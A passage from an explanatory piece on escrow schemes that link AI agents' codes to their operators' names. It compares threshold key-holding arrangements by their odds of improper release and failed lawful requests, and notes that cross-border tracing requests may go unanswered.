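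The link between code and name could be held by two offices with a rule between them, or by several independent holders under a cryptographic scheme that requires a set number of them to cooperate before anyone can read a name. He and colleagues acknowledge that the cryptographic scheme resists abuse better. Its reliability depends on how many holders there are and how many must agree. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request. If there are two holders and both must agree, an improper release succeeds 1% of the time. If there are three holders and any two are enough, it succeeds 2.8% of the time. But if each holder also has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable for a proper request, that request fails 19% of the time with the two-holder scheme and only 2.8% with the three-holder scheme.

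These figures no longer hold if the holders answer to the same official, because one improper order could reach all of them. An American scheme could spread the shares among a court, a vendor and a nonprofit that both parties accept. He and colleagues warn that managing the keys on a national scale would be expensive, and that governments would probably appoint the holders.

Escrow also doesn't work reliably across borders. He and his colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that systems for identifying agents will split along the same line. Such refusals would protect an exile whose agent criticises the government back home, but they would also mean that an American court order for the name behind a foreign operator's code might go unanswered.
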